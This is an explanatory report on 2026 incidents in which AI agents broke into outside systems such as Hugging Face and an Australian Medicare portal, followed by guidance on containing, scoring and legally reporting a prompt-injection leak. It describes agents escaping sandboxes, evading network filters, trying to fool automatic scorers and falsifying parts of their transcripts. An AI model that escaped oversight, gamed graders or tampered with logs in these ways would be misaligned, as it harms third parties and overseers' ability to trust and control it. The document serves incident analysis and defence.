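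An alert about unusual account activity finally led OpenAI to its own agents on 19 July. At first, nothing connected the alert with Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after it was breached. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

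iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026) carried a report that OpenAI did not notice for a week. That is right if the week starts when the attack ended on 13 July, but the lag from the first entry was nine days. Agents had also been on the internet for about three days before they got into Hugging Face, so an effective monitor of outgoing traffic could have given OpenAI time to prevent the attack.

Neither company could explain the attack from its own records. Hugging Face could see an intruder but couldn't tell who operated it, while OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but had not found the relevant ones. The shared credentials and server address connected the two investigations. Companies that run agents and companies that suffer break-ins therefore need a quick way to compare such details, even before either is sure what happened.

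### What the records allowed investigators to reconstruct

Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning, and the contents of the message board. The board was an unusually good source because the agents had used it to describe their plans to one another.

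Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and METR estimates that they used about $400,000 of free model access to analyse roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable, and their data was missing a small fraction of the relevant activity.

The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Even so, the tampering is a good reason to keep the independent logs described earlier.

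OpenAI and METR also explain the agents' aims differently. OpenAI describes agents looking for answers to their tasks, whereas METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A monitor that raises an alert when an agent leaves its permitted environment would work whichever explanation is right, while one that looks for malicious intent or stolen answers might not.

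Long runs on tasks that no model has completed deserve the closest monitoring. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Some of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible, and testers should remove any that turn out to be.

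OpenAI shut down the model mainly responsible for the attack and has tightened its isolation of agents and their network access. It used to focus on monitoring the reasoning of its internal coding agents, and now also monitors reasoning during training and evaluation runs. Serious alerts page staff at any hour, and responders can now end the experiment. OpenAI says that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it improved its detection methods with hindsight, so the claim is not an independent test. The June alert came two weeks before the breach and did not prevent it, so the new authority to end an experiment is at least as important as getting an earlier warning.

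### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 another internal OpenAI agent, working without the usual safeguards of a public model, was researching medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare.

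The agent retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

| Event | Date in Australia | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has documented the breach internally | By 12 August | 54 |
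| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Agency confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
| Prime Minister's office has been told | 19 September | 92 |

The delay in notifying the agency is usually reported as 84 days, counting from 18 June. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave that date, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The agent got in before dawn on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

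About two-thirds of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach, which it found only through a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It had therefore kept the necessary records but apparently had no monitor that detected the problem at the time. The failed attempt at the health institute could have been an early sign.

OpenAI took another 29 days to notify the agency, even though senior people on both sides were in contact. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the notification. OpenAI emailed an address for security tips from the public, and staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. By contrast, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on the day it found that company's credentials.

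The delay could have caused harm even though the agent apparently saw no patient records, because Services Australia did not know that the portal needed repair and someone else could have used the same weakness in the meantime. The agency's slow response added a few days, but it could not begin until OpenAI had written to the agency.

White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee on AI in October, where he apologised and described new internal measures for dealing with rogue agents. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches and acknowledged that reporting them was currently at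 their discretion.

A rapid government review led to 18 recommendations, including a reporting duty, and the government accepted them all on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the review's findings. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the review examined why the agency's own monitoring had not revealed the break-in. Federal police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

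### A fast alert and a failed stop

In another incident, on 20 September, an internal OpenAI model that was training on search tasks got past network filters and contacted a public chatbot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands* reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

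Better detection could have shortened this incident by 15 minutes at most, while a stop control that worked could have shortened it by two and a half hours. The person who acknowledges an alert should also check that the agent has stopped, because a fast acknowledgement can give false reassurance if staff assume that the automatic control has worked.

OpenAI responded in September by suspending training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It had announced a narrower pause in August, after the Hugging Face attack. The September pause ended after 11 days, on 1 October, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not announce the end until 23 October.

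During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown vulnerabilities and misconfigured services, and used them to escape isolation and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these faults and found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially" exploit while hiding from its monitors. More difficult routes may still exist, which is a concern given how persistent the agents had been in July.

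METR and Redwood Research separately reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI says it has since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

### Cases at other organisations

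After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* attributes them to misconfigured cyber security tests that had access to the open internet. Sibenco, a consultancy, says Anthropic disclosed the cases on 30 July and that they affected three organisations. Staff were able to find the breaches in Anthropic's records, but they started looking only because of another company's incident.

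Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five known cases across OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in July and August. If one involved OpenAI and three involved Anthropic, the remaining case involved Meta. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* also lists Google among the companies that disclosed similar incidents. These secondhand summaries support the view that the problem extends beyond one developer, but they contain too little detail to compare how well Meta and Google monitored their agents.

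Only the UK AI Security Institute's case includes a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. Cross reports that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of the institute's 122 test runs, or about 8 per cent. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 15 per cent. Applying that rate to office agents would be a mistake, because they have different tasks and usually more safeguards.

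Outside testers can cause incidents too. In October 2026, agents probed the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* connects the events to a third-party alignment evaluation involving Trajectory Labs, which had also tested Claude Code's auto mode for Anthropic. The agents accessed no private data. A company that hires outside testers should therefore confirm that the testers' environments are isolated, as well as its own.

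The gym assistant described earlier is the clearest example from ordinary use, and it involved no attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate advises businesses whose systems receive requests from AI assistants to plan for agents that can find and exploit vulnerabilities quickly and at scale. The gym's software, for example, could have enforced the booking limit itself.

### Detection lags compared

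In the table, each lag runs from the first known unauthorised action to discovery by the organisation running the agent. Hugging Face's earlier detection therefore doesn't shorten OpenAI's lag.

| Case | How the agent's operator found out | Detection lag | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of OpenAI's package server, 26 June | Security monitoring tool | About 1 day | Server offline 8 days later |
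| Hugging Face, 11 July | Alert about other activity, then matching credentials | 9 days | Hugging Face told the same day |
| Medicare portal, 19 June | Retrospective review | Up to 54 days | Agency told 29 days later |
| Three organisations, Anthropic models | Review after the Hugging Face attack | Until that review | Public disclosure on 30 July |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | Automatic monitor | Up to 15 minutes | Run stopped about 2.5 hours later |

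The fall from 54 days to 15 minutes suggests that OpenAI's monitoring improved, but it isn't a fair measure of how much. In September a model crossed a network boundary that OpenAI was watching closely, while the Medicare agent misused an outside website during web research. The latter is harder to distinguish from legitimate work. To measure the improvement, OpenAI would have to run its new monitor on a representative set of old transcripts not used to design it, and publish the catch rate.

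The Medicare breach and the Anthropic cases were found late mostly because monitoring was missing or poorly directed. Gaps in monitoring also contributed to the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was not yet reading agents' reasoning in evaluations. In all three, the developer had kept records that later revealed what happened, but someone needed to examine them sooner.

Excessive privileges and misconfiguration gave the agents their opportunities. Anthropic's tests had unintended internet access, and a configuration error contributed to OpenAI's September incident. Before the July attack, many OpenAI runs shared one credential for the package server, which made it easier for agents to communicate. Tighter permissions would have reduced the risk in the July case but might not have removed it, since the agents also exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities.

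Slow reporting was a clear failure only in the Medicare case. The June alert and the September stop were failures of response, which can happen even in an organisation with excellent detection and prompt disclosure. The June response depended on the judgement of the staff on duty, and the September response depended on a control that didn't work.

### How representative are these cases?

In *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, Mills (2026) suggests that the public cases are a small part of the total. Her 26 September report cites unnamed sources who say that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are examining tens of thousands of episodes. These include unsuccessful attempts and tests in which companies deliberately tried to make models misbehave, so the figure is not a count of confirmed breaches. Most of the episodes are not known to have caused harm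 outside the companies, and many would not count as incidents as defined earlier.

Mills's total is plausible given how many tests developers run. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its isolated environment in 1.5 per cent of runs in a test where it could not otherwise complete the task. At that rate, about 1.3 million runs would produce 20,000 attempts. Mills reports that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of runs or more, and her total covers many kinds of misbehaviour at several organisations. But nobody can turn her total into a rate without knowing the number of runs and the mix of tests.

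By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Only a handful of those cases are public in any detail. OpenAI may have found more cases than its competitors because it searched harder after July, so a company with fewer disclosures does not necessarily have safer agents.

The known detection lags are probably shorter than the typical lag, because undiscovered breaches have no measured lag. The retrospective reviews of 2026 found some old cases, but they could find only activity that the companies had recorded and their search methods recognised. Altman has attributed the slow pace of OpenAI's disclosures partly to the need to understand petabytes of agent logs.

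Most of the well-documented cases come from training and testing, where developers often remove safeguards and set unusually hard tasks. In early experiments, OpenAI found that using the instructions and surrounding software of its public products could reduce its models' tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This is good evidence that test rates overstate the risk of an individual customer session. There could still be many incidents in ordinary use, because customers run far more sessions, and some may go unnoticed because many customers have no security team to look through the logs.

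The companies involved also control most of the evidence. OpenAI set the period METR could investigate and was allowed to redact non-public information. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and its investigation did not extend to checking it. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that it wanted companies to remain willing to invite outside investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. The Decoder reports that METR now wants independent investigations to cover the causes of such incidents and test whether the planned fixes would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower first inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

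## How are weaknesses repaired and reported, and what does the law require?

Suppose a broadband company uses an agent to answer customers' questions about bills and faults. The company bought the agent from a software supplier, which built it on another developer's model. One Monday a security researcher reports that she made the agent reveal a customer's address and payment history by putting instructions in a fault description. She tested this on two accounts of her own, so she saw nobody else's data, and it worked in three of 20 attempts.

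### Containing the leak

The company can stop the leak before it understands the fault. An administrator revokes the credential that the agent uses to read customer records and ends any open sessions, because a session can sometimes stay active after its credential is revoked. The agent can keep answering general questions about outages while staff handle questions about accounts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend designing agents to keep working in part when some functions fail. A company that has done this will hesitate less before revoking a credential.

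The company shouldn't issue a replacement credential with the same access, because the agent acted as a confused deputy and an attacker could get it to misuse the new one too.

Staff then preserve the evidence. They copy the logs and the agent's instructions, stored notes and settings, record the model version, and suspend automatic deletion. They need to do this before anyone restarts the agent or edits its instructions, since either could destroy the conditions that produced the fault.

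Staff can check the logs to see whether anyone else has exploited the weakness. Attackers can word their instructions in many ways, but every successful attack makes the agent request the record of someone other than the logged-in user, so staff can search for those requests. Suppose they find a session from three weeks earlier in which someone obtained 40 customers' records. The company now has an incident as well as a vulnerability, and some legal deadlines have begun.

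### Reproducing the fault

Staff repeat the attack on an isolated copy of the system with invented customers. A few failures wouldn't disprove the report, so they try it 200 times and succeed 12 times (6 per cent). The researcher's higher rate of 15 per cent may have been luck, or the supplier may have changed something since her report, so staff record the model version and instructions for each run.

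They also look for the cause. The model followed a stranger's instructions, but the program that holds the records then accepted any customer number the agent sent, without checking whether it belonged to the person in the conversation.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), a companion to STPA for investigating past incidents. An analyst using CAST asks why each control failed to prevent the loss, instead of looking for one culprit. Here the analyst might learn that the company granted the wide access deliberately, because some customers ask about an elderly parent's account. The repair then has to include another way to help those customers, or somebody will soon restore the old access.

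### Why changing permissions is usually surer than changing the model

The company has several possible repairs, and it doesn't control all of them:

| Repair | Who can make it | Likely time | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the agent to the logged-in customer's record | The company or its supplier | Hours or days | Manipulate the agent, but read only their own record |
| Filter messages and replies | The company or its supplier | Days | Reword the attack until one version passes |
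| Retrain the model | The model's developer | Weeks or months | Look for an attack that the training did not cover |

Programmers limit the agent's access by changing the record program to take the customer number from the login and ignore any number in the model's request. Even an attacker who manipulates the agent every time then learns only what they could already see on their own bill. Programmers can also check this repair conclusively with an ordinary test, because the record program responds to the same request the same way every time.

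A filter doesn't give that assurance, because a persistent attacker can eventually get past even a good one. The six agencies accept that input controls only partly mitigate such risks, and they treat an agent's privileges as directly determining how much risk it can introduce. A filter is still useful as a second barrier, particularly if it checks the agent's replies for other customers' account numbers.

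The broadband company cannot retrain the model, because it rents it through its supplier. The developer may add similar attacks to the training of its next version, which could make them succeed less often against everyone who uses the model, but probably would not stop them all. The new version may also behave differently in other ways, so the company would have to retest the agent on its ordinary work.

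Changing permissions can't repair every weakness. If the agent gives a customer dangerous advice about electrical wiring, the harm is in the text itself, so restricting the agent's credentials wouldn't prevent it. Restricting access also fails when the agent needs the sensitive data to do its job. For example, a customer who shares an account may move out and ask the company to hide the new address from the other account holder. The agent may still need that address to arrange an engineer's visit. In such cases the company has to rely more on the model's behaviour, on filters and on staff, or give the task to a conventional program.

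The agencies also recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that an organisation can return to one it knows behaves well. That would help if a recent change had caused the leak, but every earlier version of the record program also lacks the check.

Language models can speed up the repair of vulnerabilities as well as their discovery. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that about 80 per cent of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no changes from a person, though people still reviewed them. He also said that engineers can spend longer debating whether an attacker could exploit a fault than fixing it would take. Ken Williams of the technology company Broadcom cautioned that AI can find a real vulnerability and still recommend a weak repair. Both can be right, because a repaired program may compile and pass its tests but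 still grant an agent more access than it needs, and only a reviewer who knows the agent's job is likely to notice.

Once the repair has withstood enough repeated attacks, the company lets a small share of customers ask account questions again and watches the logs before including everyone. It adds the researcher's attack and a legitimate request to the tests it repeats after every change. The system should pass only if the record program releases no other customer's data, because the agent may have fetched the record even if it refuses to share it. The company then updates the agent's entry in its inventory, tells the researcher and closes the report.

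### Rating a fault that appears only in some runs

A company with hundreds of open vulnerability reports needs to decide which vulnerabilities to repair first. Many companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a vulnerability from 0 to 10. The score depends on how an attack works, such as whether the attacker needs an account or a victim's help, and on the damage it can do.

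Two settings make the broadband fault awkward to score under version 3.1, which is still in wide use. "Attack complexity" is either low or high, and an attack that fails 94 per cent of the time could reasonably be either. "Scope" depends on whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component, and assessors might disagree about whether the agent and the record program are separate components. If the attacker needs an ordinary customer account and can read records but not alter them, the formula gives four possible scores:

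| | Low complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and records count as one component | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| Damage spreads from the agent to the records | 7.7 | 6.3 |

Only the 7.7 score counts as "high". The other three are "medium", so a company that allows 90 days to repair medium faults might leave its customers' records exposed for that long. Disagreements of this size happen in practice, as with EchoLeak's two published scores.

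None of the settings records how often an attack works. An attack that works 6 per cent of the time needs 12 attempts for a roughly even chance of success, while one that works 0.06 per cent of the time needs about 1,150. An assessor could mark both as highly complex and give them the same score. Version 4.0 has a separate setting for attacks that depend on conditions outside the attacker's control and may take several tries. That setting fits prompt injection better, but it also has only two values. A report is therefore more useful if it gives the number of runs and successes beside the score, along with any limit on how many attempts an attacker can make before somebody notices.

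For example, GCVE's *CWE 1427* describes a vulnerability in GitLab, a platform for developing software, that could let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. It rates the attack's complexity as high and lists the repaired versions, so a company can tell whether it needs to update.

The identifier and the score serve different purposes. At the CVE Program's forum, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out that a CVE record establishes that a vulnerability exists but doesn't establish whether an organisation should fix it first. To decide that, he said, the organisation needs to know whether attackers are using the vulnerability and whether they could reach it in the organisation's own systems. The broadband company knows that somebody has already taken 40 records, so the fault should be at the top of its list whichever of the four scores it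 chose.

### Should a model have its own CVE number?

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that the CVE register should normally cover the software around a model, not the model itself. It compares attacks on models with SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the application is at fault for passing on an unsafe query. NVIDIA would make an exception only if the model failed at its intended function in a way that breaches security, and the problem is specific enough to that model for an identifier to help people repair it. Susceptibility to hostile prompts does not meet the second condition because all models share it.

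NVIDIA makes one exception, for a model that someone has deliberately corrupted during training so that a hidden trigger changes its behaviour. In that case, users could identify the corrupted file and replace it, as they would a faulty version of a program.

The CVE Board's AI working group told the board something similar, that it had found most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models. The group drafted a playbook on when AI vulnerabilities, including prompt injection, should receive an identifier. The GitLab record and EchoLeak fit this approach because each identifies a product. The broadband fault would also fit if the supplier had sold the same record program to other companies, because those companies would need to know about it.

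NVIDIA's argument about what a CVE is for is persuasive, but buyers need some information that CVEs don't provide. The competition results described earlier showed that the same attacks can succeed three times as often against one model as against another. Buyers can't learn this from a CVE, because the difference is one of degree and no version is entirely safe. Published test results are a better source. The AI cases already in the register are also hard to find. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, had to build a system of AI agents to sort records from 2021 to 2025 into attacks on AI, faults in its supply chain and cases unrelated to AI.

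### Severity scales made for AI

Some organisations have written their own severity scales. Microsoft (2023) extended its severity ratings to AI so that its engineers and outside researchers could discuss a report in the same terms. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data or use that user's privileges without the user doing anything. If the user has to click on something, the rating drops to Important.

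The broadband fault would be Critical on this scale because no victim has to do anything, although it scored no more than 7.7 under CVSS. Microsoft also considers how easy an attack is, but the scale has no rule for how a 6 per cent success rate would affect the rating. Microsoft gives no security rating to injections that only change what the model writes, and assesses them separately as content issues. It also doesn't accept the extraction of a model's hidden instructions as a vulnerability.

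One strength of the scale for agents is that it rates faults by their consequences. Corrupting a model's training data is Critical if the model makes decisions about other people, but Low if only the attacker sees the results. 0DIN, which pays researchers for flaws in AI models, instead gives each type of flaw a range of ratings, such as Low to High for prompt injection. Researchers therefore can't compare ratings from different programmes unless they know what each one counts.

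OWASP is developing a system for scoring vulnerabilities in AI agents, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026) announced the latest draft in March, in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The system adjusts a CVSS 4.0 score for ten factors that can amplify the risk. It also treats untraceable agents as a core risk, which OWASP's Top 10 for agents does not.

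This could help a company distinguish a fault in a drafting tool from the same fault in an agent that makes payments. The arithmetic is somewhat questionable, though, because an assessor's ratings of 0, 0.5 or 1 for a factor put cases in order without establishing that the two steps are equally large, and adding ten such ratings treats them as if they were. OWASP includes a caveat about this. A company would do better to use the total to sort its queue than to treat the difference between 7.9 and 8.1 as meaningful.

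### How a finder reports a weakness

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a vulnerability privately, gives the maker time to repair it and then publishes the details, usually on an agreed date. Ninety days is a common limit. The delay protects users until a repair exists, and the date puts pressure on a maker who might otherwise do nothing. Repair times range from hours, as in the Hacktron case, to months, as with EchoLeak.

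Prompt injection doesn't fit this arrangement neatly, because the developer may never remove the weakness completely. The same text may also work on other companies' products, so the finder may need to contact several developers at once. When she publishes, she can describe the type of attack, its effect and the change in permissions that contained it, without printing the text that worked.

A good report of an AI fault gives the number of attempts and successes, the model version if the finder knows it, and the time of each attempt so that the supplier can find it in its logs. Speakers at the CVE Program's forum also asked for concise reports with a test that reproduces the problem and, where possible, a proposed fix. Daniel Larson of CISA, the US cyber security agency, warned that overloaded suppliers may struggle to confirm findings within the usual disclosure periods. If a supplier hasn't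 replied as the deadline approaches, it may therefore have a backlog rather than dispute the finding.

Researchers also face legal risk. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the federal computer misuse law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't prevent a company from suing, and it is less clear how it applies to someone who tests a model for dangerous advice rather than security flaws. A company can reduce the uncertainty by publishing a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow stated rules. The broadband company can make this promise only for itself, so the researcher may still need permission from the supplier and the model's developer. She also protected herself by using her own accounts, taking no more data than she needed and reporting promptly.

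It is harder to know where to report behaviour that isn't a software fault, such as an agent that encourages a distressed customer to harm himself. Some of the practitioners Rao and colleagues consulted had this difficulty. The first place to try is the company that runs the agent, since it can switch the agent off, and the next is the model's developer. A bounty programme that covers model behaviour may accept the report even if a conventional one would reject it. If harm has occurred, the finder can also submit the case to a public record such as the AI Incident Database, or complain to the relevant regulator. None of these routes guarantees that other companies using the same model will hear about the problem.

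The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, a guide for organisations on sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities with government and industry. Participation is voluntary, and the guide is written more for companies than for an individual researcher who wants to report a single worrying conversation.

### What the EU AI Act requires

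The EU AI Act distinguishes a provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, from a deployer, which uses the system in its work. In this example the supplier is the provider and the broadband company is the deployer. Most of the Act's duties on monitoring and oversight apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit.

| Article | Duty | Who bears it | Applies from |
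|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Provider of a high-risk system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 14 | Design it so that people can understand, override and stop it | Provider of a high-risk system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 15 | Make it accurate, robust and resistant to attack | Provider of a high-risk system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
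| 26 | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor use and keep logs | Deployer of a high-risk system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 55 | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | August 2025 |
| 72 | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use | Provider of a high-risk system | August 2026 |
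| 73 | Report serious incidents | Provider of a high-risk system | August 2026 |

The later dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Article 113*, as amended, sets 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The European Union says it delayed the dates because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

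The amendment postponed Article 26 but not the reporting duty, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still lists 2 August 2026 as the starting date. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so providers can reasonably argue that they have nothing to report until then. A cautious provider would prepare now, because the duty leaves little time once it applies.

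The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. The report is due within 15 days of the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if somebody has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare breach 29 days after documenting it, nearly twice the longest of these limits, though Article 73 didn't cover that case.

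Article 26, as quoted in Blue Note Logic's guide to the Act, also requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer delays, the provider may lose part of its 15 days. The European Commission's *Article 26* also sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs. That would easily cover the three weeks in the broadband case, where a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would only just have found the theft.

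Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before conducting any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the cause. Revoking a credential to stop a leak seems compatible with this rule, because the purpose is containment rather than investigation. Rewriting the agent's instructions to see whether the fault disappears could breach it unless the provider works on a copy.

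The broadband company's agent probably isn't high-risk, since it answers questions about bills. That would change if the company let it decide which customers could have a contract on credit. Until then, the duty that most clearly applies is the European Union's general requirement that every provider and deployer take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate AI systems. This is weaker than the original requirement, which was to ensure AI literacy.

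Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission (2025) excluded those reports from its draft guidance on Article 73. The AI Office also supervises AI systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. If OpenAI sold a high-risk agent built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, but a national authority would supervise an unrelated company using the agent.

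### Laws that apply to the stolen records

Data protection law covers the broadband company's incident whether or not an AI system was involved. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the company must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the 40 customers if the risk to them is high. If staff found the earlier session on Monday afternoon, the deadline for notifying the authority is Thursday afternoon, long before a complete investigation could finish.

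The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may also apply. It covers products with digital elements, which include most software and connected devices that companies sell in the EU, with or without AI. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer has had to report any vulnerability in its product that an attacker is actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report later.

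Whether this law covers an AI product depends largely on how the maker supplies it. The law clearly covers a commercial coding agent that developers install on their computers. It usually does not cover an agent that people use only through a website, but a remote service counts as part of a product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The law might therefore cover the broadband company's agent as a feature of the company's mobile app but not on its website.

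The researcher's report alone would not trigger this duty, because she is not an attacker, but discovering the earlier theft would, because the theft is evidence of exploitation. A manufacturer that never searches its logs may not learn that it has something to report.

The European Union confirms that a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements counts as meeting the cyber security part of Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers that part. The manufacturer must still meet Article 15's accuracy requirements and the duties on logging and oversight.

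### State laws in the United States

California and New York have passed laws for the companies that develop the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

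Both laws are mainly about catastrophic harm. A leak of 40 customers' records wouldn't count under either, even if a covered developer had made the model. Neither law requires the broadband company to monitor its agent.

Other state laws apply to ordinary users of AI. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate when making decisions such as hiring and dismissal, and has required them to tell people when they use it for those decisions. California's employment rules similarly cover automated decisions and require employers to keep the related records for four years. The broadband company would have to consider these laws if it used an agent to screen job applicants in those states. It would consult the states' data breach laws about the stolen records, which cover different kinds of information from state to state.

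### Standards and voluntary commitments

The UK government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI sets out principles for the whole life of an AI system, including monitoring its behaviour, publishing a way to report vulnerabilities and planning for incidents. ETSI, a European standards body, developed the code's approach into a standard, EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Companies are not legally required to follow the standard, even though it uses the word "shall" throughout.

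Following EN 304 223 doesn't prove compliance with the AI Act either. The European Union gives that legal benefit to harmonised standards listed in its Official Journal, and their late arrival was one of its reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. Companies can still use EN 304 223 to start on the security work without waiting for the law.

The White House accord of September 2026, in which leading AI companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, is voluntary too, and no court can enforce it. Only developers signed it, so it doesn't cover the many companies that use their models. It may still influence behaviour if auditors publish what they find. A reporting law has the advantage that companies can't withdraw from it when a report would embarrass them.

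A contract can make a voluntary standard binding. The broadband company could require its supplier to follow EN 304 223, report known faults within 24 hours, provide logs during an investigation and give notice before changing the model. For an agent that isn't high-risk, those terms would give the company more control over monitoring and repair than the AI Act does. A small customer may lack the bargaining power to get such terms, and its best protection is then to limit what the agent can read.
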